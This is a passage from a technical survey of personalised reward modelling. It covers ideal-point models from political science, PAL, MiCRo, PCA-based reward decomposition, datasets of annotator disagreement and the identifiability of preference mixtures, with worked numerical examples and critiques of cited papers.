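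This is a bell-shaped curve, where β sets the height and ω sets how fast it falls. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) With Gumbel noise, the chance of a yes vote is σ(utility of yes − utility of no), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Poole and Rosenthal chose the bell shape because they thought legislators hardly notice small departures from their ideal point, or the difference between two outcomes that are both far from it.

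Their program, NOMINATE, estimates β, the position of every legislator, and the positions of the yes and no outcomes in every vote. They fixed ω at 0.5 because the data could barely separate its effect from that of β. NOMINATE updates β, then the outcomes, then the legislators, each time holding the rest fixed. On US Senate votes from 1979 to 1981, it almost always converged within five rounds.

The method needs legislators to make some mistakes. If they always voted for the nearer outcome, outcomes at −0.1 and 0.1 would produce the same votes as outcomes at −0.9 and 0.9, and the votes would reveal only the midpoint.

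Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, fitted a similar model to 444,326 individual votes in the 1999–2000 House of Representatives. Using a single left–right position per member, it classified 89.9% of them correctly. Some were easy to classify, since the data included about 200 roll calls lopsided enough for NOMINATE to discard.

Poole writes in *NOMINATE* that describing Congress in the 1960s and 1970s required a second dimension, because Northern Democrats, Southern Democrats and Republicans formed three loose blocs. The model can also fit individuals badly. It placed Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat who was strongly pro-labour and opposed abortion, left of centre, and classified only 75.6% of his votes correctly, against 88.1% for the House as a whole.

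None of this shows that one or two dimensions would be enough for chatbot responses. Parties organise votes in Congress, and each House member in Clinton and colleagues' data cast about a thousand votes, mostly on the same questions as the other members. Most annotators supply far fewer comparisons.

### Why squared distance is convenient

Clinton and colleagues replaced the bell with minus the squared distance. Write v_A and v_B for the positions of two responses and a for a person's ideal point. Then

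r(A) − r(B) = ‖v_B − a‖² − ‖v_A − a‖²
= 2(v_A − v_B) · a + ‖v_B‖² − ‖v_A‖².

The term ‖a‖² appears in both rewards and cancels, so the gap is linear in the ideal point. The gap equals 2(v_A − v_B) · (a − m), where m is the midpoint between the responses. The line through m perpendicular to the line joining the responses separates people who prefer A from people who prefer B.

Suppose that Ann's ideal answer has 200 words and Ben's has 300, and measure length in hundreds of words.

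| | Reward for 100 words | Reward for 400 words | Gap in favour of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −(1 − 2)² = −1 | −(4 − 2)² = −4 | −3 |
| Ben | −(1 − 3)² = −4 | −(4 − 3)² = −1 | +3 |

The formula gives the same gaps, 2 × (4 − 1) × (a − 2.5), so Ann picks the short answer and Ben the long one, each 95% of the time. But if the long answer has 600 words instead, Ben's reward for it is −9, and he too picks the 100-word answer.

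Once the map is known, finding someone's ideal point is a logistic regression. The model is also close to a mixed logit with squared length as an extra attribute, because a person's reward is 2a · v − ‖v‖² plus a constant. People put different weights on the coordinates v but the same weight, −1, on ‖v‖².

Linearity implies very strong preferences for people whose ideal points are far from both answers. Someone who wants 2,000 words would have a gap of 105 in favour of the 400-word answer over the 100-word one, whereas with a bell-shaped curve they would be almost indifferent. In *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) used data to choose between the two shapes and found that legislators' utility was very nearly bell-shaped.

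Choices depend only on distances, so they can't determine the map's origin or orientation. In the example, adding 5 to every position, including Ann's and Ben's, changes no reward. Reversing every sign puts long answers on the left but also changes no reward. With two dimensions, say length and formality, rotating the map by 45 degrees makes each axis a mix of the two but leaves every prediction the same.

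Clinton and colleagues estimate a direction and a threshold for each vote instead of two positions, so stretching the space also leaves the predictions unchanged. To determine positions uniquely in d dimensions, they need d(d + 1) constraints. In one dimension, that means two constraints, such as fixing Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1.

### How PAL learns the map

Roll-call models estimate separate parameters for every vote. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared before, so it must infer a response's position from its text. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, learns to do this. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and a later paper also titled *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added guarantees about new users.

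PAL starts from a pretrained model's embeddings of a prompt x and a response y. A small network f, shared by all users, maps these to a position. PAL also learns K prototypes and describes user i by K nonnegative weights wᵢₖ that sum to one. The two variants differ in what the prototypes are.

In PAL-A, each prototype pₖ is a point, and the user's ideal point is a weighted average of them:

aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ pₖ, rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵢ)‖².

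(Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their notation a smaller reward is better.) In PAL-B, each prototype is a function gₖ of the prompt, so the same user can want a brief answer about train times and a long one about a diagnosis:

zᵢ(x) = Σₖ wᵢₖ gₖ(x), rᵢ(x, y) = f(y) · zᵢ(x).

This looks like a different kind of model, but PAL-B forces f(y) to have length 1, and then

−‖f(y) − zᵢ‖² = 2 f(y) · zᵢ − 1 − ‖zᵢ‖².

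The last two terms are the same for every response, so PAL-B is an ideal-point model too, with all the responses on the surface of a sphere.

Each training step takes a random batch of comparisons, computes each user's ideal point from that user's current weights, and measures the point's distance from the two responses. Gradient descent then adjusts the map, the prototypes and the weights together, so training doesn't need the separate step that expectation-maximization uses to assign users to types. The data must still record which comparisons came from the same user.

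### Between types and a continuum

A PAL user with all their weight on one prototype belongs to a discrete type. Other weights put the user between types. Because the reward gap is linear in the ideal point and the weights add up to one, a user's gap is the weighted average of the prototypes' gaps. This holds exactly in PAL-B, and in PAL-A when f is linear.

PAL can therefore describe the annotator who chose the long answer 12 times out of 20, whom the two-type mixture model placed almost entirely in one type. If the prototypes have gaps of +2.2 and −2.2, PAL can fit a weight of 0.59 on the prototype that favors long answers. The annotator's gap is then 0.59 × 2.2 − 0.41 × 2.2, or about 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of another long choice. More data makes the weight more precise without pushing it toward 0 or 1.

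To place a new user, PAL freezes the map and the prototypes and fits only the weights. A few comparisons can narrow down the user's ideal point a lot, because each one indicates which side of the midpoint between two options it is probably on. If Ann prefers 100 words to 400, her ideal is probably below 250. If she then prefers 200 words to 100, it is probably above 150. Comparisons between closer options are less reliable, as Ann would pick 200 words over 100 only 73% of the time.

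Chen and colleagues prove a bound for PAL-A with a linear map. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a new user's extra prediction loss is at most

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m),

where D is the number of input features, N the number of users in the training data and m the number of comparisons from the new user. The second term is the encouraging one, since m has to grow only with the number of prototypes and not with the number of features. But the first term covers errors in the map. With 4,096 features it stays above 1, the largest loss possible, until the training data include about 17 million people. PAL may do far better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In Chen and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, 20 comparisons were enough to predict new users' choices about as well as those of existing users, though every user there belonged to one of two artificial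 types, who liked long or short summaries.

PAL can't place anyone outside the range of its prototypes. If the map is linear and the prototypes are at 200 and 300 words, the closest PAL can place a reader who wants 500 words is at 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive.

The prototypes need not resemble any group of people, so their number need not match the number of camps. For example, prototypes at 100 and 400 words put Ann at 200 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and prototypes at 0 and 500 words also put her there with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

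### Quality, and axes without names

Coombs distinguished comparisons of order (which has more?) from comparisons of proximity (which is nearer?), as the Personality Project explains. Accuracy seems to belong with order, because nobody's ideal answer is only moderately accurate.

A learned map can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same ideal on one axis, at zero errors, and placing responses farther from it the more errors they contain. The model can include any quality that all users value equally this way, but doing so requires one more dimension. If some people care about accuracy more than others, the map can put their ideal points at different distances beyond the best available response. The predictions may be good, but these ideal points no longer describe answers that anyone could write.

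Preferences with two peaks are harder to fit. A user might like one-line answers and full essays but dislike anything in between. No position on a line running from short to long fits this user. A plane can, with the short answer at (−1, 0), the essay at (1, 0), the medium answer at (0, 1) and the user at (0, −1), because the user is then closer to both extremes than to the medium answer. With enough dimensions and a flexible f, the spatial model can fit almost any pattern of choices, so a good fit is weak evidence that people share a map. The claim about Congress was interesting because a single dimension explained so many votes. PAL's developers choose the number of dimensions, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on simulated personas, anything from 4 to 64 gave similar accuracy.

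The model doesn't determine what the axes mean, because rotating the map changes no prediction. Political scientists call NOMINATE's main axis liberal–conservative because they know the politics of legislators such as Kennedy and Helms, though the axis may partly reflect party discipline. A developer who doesn't know the annotators would have to read the responses at each end of an axis and guess what it represents.

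### When a varied population helps

A shared map should be easier to learn from people who want different things, and Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to determine exactly when this holds. Like Park and colleagues, Kang assumes that user i's reward is λᵢ · φ(x, y), where the features φ are shared and the weights λᵢ are personal. Ideal points fit this form, with features (v, ‖v‖²) and weights (2a, −1).

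Suppose a learner has the right weights but its features are off by g(x, y). User i's reward is then off by λᵢ · g. Kang's diversity condition requires the average of (λᵢ · g)² over users and responses to stay above some fixed positive number for every error g that would change some users' top-ranked responses, so that the error shows up in people's choices. Park and colleagues' condition, that the users' weights span the feature space, is enough to guarantee this.

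Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favouring the responses the model scores highest loses only a bounded amount of reward, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the loss for every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The negative half of this result is weak because Kang's other assumptions already guarantee the condition. If λᵢ · g is zero for every user, then every user's rewards are right, and so are their top-ranked responses. The top-ranked responses are also right if the average error in rewards is tiny but not zero. Kang assumes a compact set of possible models, which makes the worst-case error tiny too, and a minimum gap between each user's best and second-best response, which such a small error can't overturn. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance doesn't assume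 the diversity condition. The simulations don't test the negative half either, because every simulated population is diverse.

Diversity among annotators matters more for new users, whom these theorems exclude by assuming a fixed set of users. Suppose all the annotators want the same moderately formal tone but differ about length. Their choices show how far each response is from that tone but not in which direction, because a response that is too formal loses as much reward as one that is too casual by the same amount. The model can still predict these annotators well, but it can't tell which responses to offer a new user who wants a more formal tone.

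## Disagreement as a mixture of labelling criteria rather than of people

Discrete types, latent vectors and ideal points all describe traits that stay fixed across an annotator's comparisons. But an annotator may judge one comparison by accuracy, another by how quickly the answers can be read and a third by kindness. The components of the mixture are then criteria, and a model that assigns each person a single type misdescribes the data even if its components are correct.

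Annotators often have to choose their own criteria for judging responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation protocols underspecify these criteria and leave the reward model to learn them from the annotators' preferences.

Suppose two equally common components choose long answers 90% and 10% of the time, and an annotator chooses long, long, short, short. If the annotator belongs to one component throughout, the probability of this sequence is 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081. If each comparison draws its component independently, each choice is equally likely to be long or short, and the probability is 0.0625, nearly eight times as high. Four long choices in a row instead favour a fixed component, with a probability of 0.33 compared with 0.0625. Without annotator identifiers, the two accounts fit equally well.

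### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

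They then sorted samples of the divided pairs by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
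| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The claim that most are not mistakes is well supported, but the table describes how the responses differ, not why each annotator chose as they did. In one pair, the responses use 356 words and 53 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Annotators who disagreed may have lasting preferences about length, or they may have imagined different people asking. In another pair, the prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server". The model describes itself as a database server in one response and displays a command line in the other. Annotators could disagree about that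 pair without having different tastes.

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators. In a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The researchers also tested whether a small gap in a Bradley-Terry model could identify strongly divided pairs, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference, although in theory it should help because the best fit reproduces the vote share. Models that predict a mean and a variance for each response did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, but this is still a weak signal.

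### Two instructions, one set of values

Hidden context is whatever affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. It need not be a fact about the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues write utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. The mathematics of pooled training is the same whether z stands for a person, an objective or a lapse of judgment.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and one response explains how while the other declines. Suppose also that all annotators have identical values and agree that the explanation is more useful and the refusal safer. They choose the explanation 90% of the time when asked for the more helpful response, and 10% of the time when asked for the less harmful one. If half the labels come from each instruction, a two-component mixture fits perfectly. If each annotator also works under only one instruction, expectation-maximization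 will assign the annotators with high confidence to two types that differ only in which instruction the developer gave them.

The HH dataset combines comparisons labelled for helpfulness with comparisons labelled for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

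| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Predicts which response is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness labels | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

Distributional preference learning can detect the hidden instruction without being given it. The method assigns each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In the version with a mean and a variance, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of their distributions cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method can show that a variable is missing, but not whether that variable is a difference between people or between tasks. In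 this case, the developer could have recorded the instruction.

### Mixing by comparison in MiCRo

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, needs no annotator identifiers because it treats each comparison as a separate draw from K components. The weights depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred to B | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

All components share a frozen reward model, and each adds one linear layer that turns the model's features into a score. A small network, the router, maps the prompt to a weight for each component. The training objective includes a bonus for spreading the weights evenly, which discourages the router from giving most of the weight to one component.

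In a second stage, the developer adds context to the prompt, such as an instruction to keep the answer simple, and supplies some comparisons made with that context in mind. The reward functions stay fixed while the router learns. For each comparison, the router's target weight for component k is proportional to

wₖ · pₖ^(1/τ),

where pₖ is the probability that the component gives to the observed choice, and a smaller τ makes the weights shift more sharply. With τ at 1, the target is the component's responsibility for that single comparison. If two components start with equal weights and give the choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the targets are 0.82 and 0.18. The router learns to predict these targets from the prompt and context, so it can later serve a new user who states what they want but has compared nothing. Shen and colleagues used 50 comparisons per criterion for this stage.

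Shen and colleagues call the mixture components subpopulations, but their main experiments contain no groups of people. HelpSteer2's annotators rated every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned each attribute's ratings into separate comparisons, dropped the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest. The same pair can appear twice with opposite labels, once for correctness and once for verbosity. The components did specialise in different attributes, so the method can separate criteria that someone has mixed together, but it can't show how often real annotators switch between them. Because HelpSteer2's annotators rated every response on every attribute, a prompt gives little clue to which attribute produced a label. This may explain why letting the mixture weights depend on the prompt improved accuracy on HelpSteer2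 by only about 1%.

### Decomposed reward models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for criteria without fitting a mixture. Their decomposed reward models use principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings, a method that P3L later took from this work and applied to robots. Each direction serves as a reward function. An eight-billion-parameter model yields 4,096 of them, which are then reweighted using a new user's comparisons.

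Luo and colleagues used 550,000 comparisons and a smaller model, and found that one direction predicted choices about humour with 96% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single reward model. The same direction tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. PCA forces its directions to be at right angles, whereas real criteria overlap, so a direction needn't match any one criterion. Luo and colleagues did not examine the directions by hand.

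Their theoretical case for PCA contains a sign error. They argue that training a reward vector w on the embedding differences z leads roughly to a principal component. For small reward gaps,

1 − σ(w · z) ≈ ½ − (w · z)/4.

Once the differences between chosen and rejected responses are centred on zero, the gradient of the log-likelihood is about −Cw/4, where C is the covariance matrix of the differences. Luo and colleagues write an unspecified constant in place of −1/4, and their conclusion holds only if that constant is positive. With the correct sign, the likelihood favours the direction of least variance among vectors of a given length. Centring also removes the average difference, which is much of what a reward model learns from.

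The method can work without this argument, but PCA accounts for only part of its improvement over a single reward model. With the smaller model and five comparisons for each of five attributes, 100 principal directions reached 90% accuracy, 100 random directions reached 85%, and a single reward model reached 71%. Most of the gain came from having many directions to reweight. PCA mattered more with the larger model, where principal directions reached 93%, the better set of random directions 88%, and a single reward model 84%.

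### Several orderings from one language model

A mixture can also fit the choices of a single annotator. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair within each of four sets: 50 jokes, 50 possible victims of a self-driving car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The models repeated each comparison with four wordings and in both orders.

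If choices come from one ordering plus independent noise, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. On every task, all seven models broke this rule more than noise would explain, even with wording and order held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

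Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which one of up to five orderings, drawn at random, decides each comparison, with some chance of a coin toss instead. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, and it improved most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the dilemmas, the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the fit became less reliable at five orderings in their simulations.

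These orderings don't necessarily represent values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its population orderings and 41st in the dominant one, which reflects confusion about a fact. A mixture also doesn't account for every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule on the moral dilemmas too, yet the mixture there had only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent check on the components.

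They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the same dilemmas. One ordering, with a weight of 59%, favours sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favours sparing doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. These weights are shares of comparisons rather than of people, because the mixture draws a new ordering for each comparison. They therefore don't show whether a quarter of people favour executives or most people do so in a quarter of their answers.

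### Repeated labels and recorded reasons

Repeated labels could separate some of these explanations:

| Source of disagreement | One person, same pair twice | Two people, same pair | One person, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting tastes | Mostly agree | Often disagree | Same criterion |
| Criterion picked afresh each time | Often disagree | Disagree equally often | Criterion varies at random |
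| Criterion set by the prompt | Mostly agree | Mostly agree | Criterion varies with the prompt |
| Lasting reading of the instructions | Mostly agree | Often disagree | Same criterion |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators who interpret "helpful" differently. Some take it to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others actionable. Each annotator could be consistent, so repeating the same comparisons would not reveal that they were using different criteria. The remedy would be better instructions rather than personalisation.

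The few repeat judgments available suggest that annotators are often inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Someone who picks their favoured response 80% of the time would agree with themselves about as often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But participants judged answers to their own questions, so nobody else's labels are available for comparison.

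Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same participant scored identical responses at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classed 25 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Only those 14 resemble a change of criterion, and this interpretation is a guess because there are no recorded reasons for the scores.

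Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful work shifts what annotators reward, and that people working under the same conditions may shift together. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. If it is right, two annotators could agree more with each other than with their own earlier labels.

Asking annotators for their reasons gives more direct evidence of the criteria they use. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded whether annotators chose a response for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. The association between these reasons and agreement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

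*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in how people reward chatbot responses, most of all in how they reward length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. Estimates of each participant's weights agreed poorly between the two halves of their conversations, but the reasons they reported were much more stable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. These reasons tracked the qualities that participants saw in each response, so they were not just a habit of ticking the same box. This counts against a pure mixture of criteria, since people who picked a criterion at random each time would not keep returning to the same reasons.

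## Can the hidden types be recovered from the data?

Most datasets record annotators' choices but not their reasons. Whether the hidden types can be recovered from choices alone depends on how many options people choose from and how many choices each person makes.

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities for the data. More data of the same kind can't make a model identifiable, because the definition already assumes unlimited data. No mixture meets this definition exactly, since swapping the names of two types changes the parameters but not the predictions. This ambiguity is harmless, so theorists ask only for identifiability up to relabelling. Strict identifiability requires this for all parameter values, while generic identifiability allows exceptions that have probability zero when parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

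Even a single Bradley-Terry model has identifiable scores only if the modeller fixes their additive constant and a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, as Fang and colleagues explain. Chatbot data don't meet the second condition, because annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. Modellers get around this by assuming that the same features determine rewards on every prompt. Many theorems about mixtures instead concern a fixed list of items, each with its own free score, so they are only a rough guide to reward models.

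### Rankings of a shared list

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A person picks a favourite from the whole list, then from what remains, and so on, choosing each item with probability proportional to its strength. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of K types over m items is not identifiable when K is at least (m + 1)/2. Recovering two types therefore requires at least four items, and recovering three requires at least six.

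Their proof makes all the items but one equally strong, so a ranking is informative only about where the remaining item lands. With three answers, their construction gives pairs of populations like this one, in which every type treats answers 2 and 3 alike:

| | Chance that each type ranks answer 1 first | Answer 1 first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population X | 0.6 for 80% of people, 0.2 for 20% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
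| Population Y | 0.4 for 70% of people, 0.8 for 30% | 52% | 29% | 19% |

The match is exact, so no one could tell the populations apart even with unlimited rankings, although a fifth of the people in X like answer 1 least and everyone in Y likes it best.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that two types are strictly identifiable when there are at least four items. With m ≥ 6 items, up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! (factorial) types are generically identifiable, which allows two types with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in this range a practitioner may not need to worry much about the exceptions that generic identifiability allows.

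Gormley and Murphy fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. Four blocs are too many for strict identifiability with five candidates, and the generic identifiability result requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the same ballots equally well. Nobody has shown that one does, but Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone who interprets the blocs should first check that they are unique.

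### Pairs and partial rankings

Most people won't rank a long list. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extend the result to people who rank only their top l₁ items, or who rank small subsets of up to l₂ items. K types are not identifiable from such data when

K ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1) / 2,

with l₂ set to 1 if nobody ranks subsets. For pairs alone, l₁ is 0 and l₂ is 2, so the limit is 1.5 and even two types fail. Two types also fail when people only pick a favourite from sets of up to three. Among four or more items, two types become strictly identifiable if people supply any of the following:

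- their top three items in order;
- their top two in order, plus comparisons of every pair;
- favourites from every set of two, three and four items;
- full rankings of every set of four.

The failure for pairs is unusual. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley-Terry types are generically identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five items. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns (four relative scores for each type, plus the population share), while four items give only six pairs for seven unknowns.

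Zhang and colleagues turn the choice rates into polynomial equations and count the solutions, because having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution. They prove that, under conditions they can check by computer, almost all parameters give the same number of solutions as one worked example. For their example, a computer algebra program finds exactly two solutions, which differ only in how the types are labeled.

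| Data from each person | Two types strictly identifiable? | Two types generically identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of a pair | No | Yes, from five items |
| One favourite out of three | No | Yes, from four items |
| One favourite out of two, three or four | Yes, from four items | Yes, from four items |
| One full ranking | Yes, from four items | Yes, from four items |

Anonymous comparisons can therefore reveal two types in principle, if many people compare the same five items. But the proof doesn't cover three or more types, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how much data an algorithm would need.

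### Mirror images

Chidambaram and colleagues describe a simple population that binary choices can't identify. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Half the population has weights w and the other half has −w. If two responses differ by d in their features, the share of people who choose the first is

½ σ(w · d) + ½ σ(−w · d) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every pair splits 50/50 whatever w is, so a sharply divided population produces the same data as one in which everybody tosses a coin.

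The split doesn't have to be even. Compare the divided population in the sleep example (80% at +2.2, 20% at −2.2) with a partly indifferent one, in which 60% have a gap of +2.2 and 40% don't care:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5.

If rewards are linear in length, the two populations also have the same overall choice rates for every other pair of lengths. When two equally large groups have exactly opposite preferences, their choices average to an even split, so replacing them with the same number of indifferent people leaves the overall rates unchanged. But a fifth of the divided population wants short answers, while nobody in the partly indifferent population does.

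Exact mirror images are rare among all possible parameters, but near-mirror images cause almost as much trouble. If the minority's gap were −2.0 instead of −2.2, the two populations would no longer match exactly, but their choice rates would differ by less than half a percentage point at any difference in length. Detecting that would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Researchers also often fit mixtures because annotators fall into two camps that want nearly opposite things.

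### Adding a third option

If annotators instead choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, with the medium one halfway between the others in reward, both types in the divided population choose the medium answer 23% of the time. Indifferent people choose it a third of the time, which raises the rate in the partly indifferent population to 27%. People with a strong preference for either short or long answers choose the medium one less often, so the two camps' effects on its rate add up instead of cancelling.

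Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove a much more general result. Under certain conditions, choices determine the whole distribution of tastes in a mixed logit, without any assumption that it is normal or consists of types. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for reward models in which each person makes one choice. It has four conditions:

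- People choose from at least three options.
- Extreme tastes are not too common. If mₗ is the average of ‖w‖ˡ, every mₗ is finite and Σ mₗ^(−1/l) = ∞, which is called the Carleman condition.
- The options' features vary over an open set around zero, which means that the data include small changes in every direction.
- People's tastes are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The way choice probabilities curve as the features vary slightly around zero gives the moments of the taste distribution, such as its mean and variance. If the moments satisfy the Carleman condition, only one distribution has them. With two options, however, the logistic curve gives only the odd moments, such as the mean, and not the even ones, which measure how widely people differ.

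The theorem is consistent with Zhao and Xia's result that favourites out of three are not enough. In their model, each item's score is a free parameter, so a finite list of items gives only a finite number of choice rates. The theorem of Fox and colleagues instead assumes that features vary continuously and that the same weights w govern every choice.

These conditions probably don't all hold for text. The Carleman condition is harmless, since any finite set of types satisfies it. Independence is less plausible when people write their own prompts, as in PRISM. The condition on features is the hardest to meet, because a language model's responses won't vary freely in thousands of directions. Small changes also produce nearly random choices, so estimating the moments this way would take a very large number of people. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the features in advance, whereas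 a reward model usually learns them from the same choices. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the extension to nonlinear rewards.

### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option with their EM-DPO algorithm, which trains one policy per type. They used 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then created three artificial personalities, each a list of weights on those traits:

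- P1 = (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), for 30% of users;
- P2 = −P1, for 30% of users;
- P3 = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0), for 40% of users.

A phrase's reward was its score multiplied by the personality's weight on that trait. Each simulated user made one noisy choice from two or three phrases. The table shows how well the best policy for each personality predicted that personality's choices. The margins measure how strongly that policy favoured the chosen phrase over the rejected one, compared with the original model.

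| Method | Accuracy on P1 | P2 | P3 | Margin on P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Clustering by text, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Clustering by text, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
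| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The third option helped EM-DPO with the mirror-image personalities, as the theory predicts, but it closed only about 28% of the gap to the true-type accuracy for P1 and 15% for P2. Some of the remaining gap may come from the amount of data, since the true-type policies had plenty of data. Clustering by text had a larger margin on P1, and the single policy predicted P3 best, so Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that EM-DPO with three options did best on both measures is too strong.

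The improvement may also be partly due to chance. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is about three percentage points. The single policy's scores suggest errors of roughly this size. P1 and P2 have exactly opposite preferences, so the policy's accuracies for them on the same phrases should add up to 100%, but they add up to 104.4%.

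A user who picks a favourite from three phrases reveals the results of two comparisons, so the users with three options supplied more information than those with two. Running the binary version with twice as many users would help show whether the third option matters for identifiability or just adds data.

### Several labels from each person

Mirror-image groups cancel out across the population, but one person's choices don't cancel in the same way. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of +2 and half have a gap of −2. Each chooses their preferred answer 88% of the time, so two labels by one person on the same pair agree

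0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79%

of the time. Labels from two strangers agree 50% of the time, and so would two labels from someone tossing a coin.

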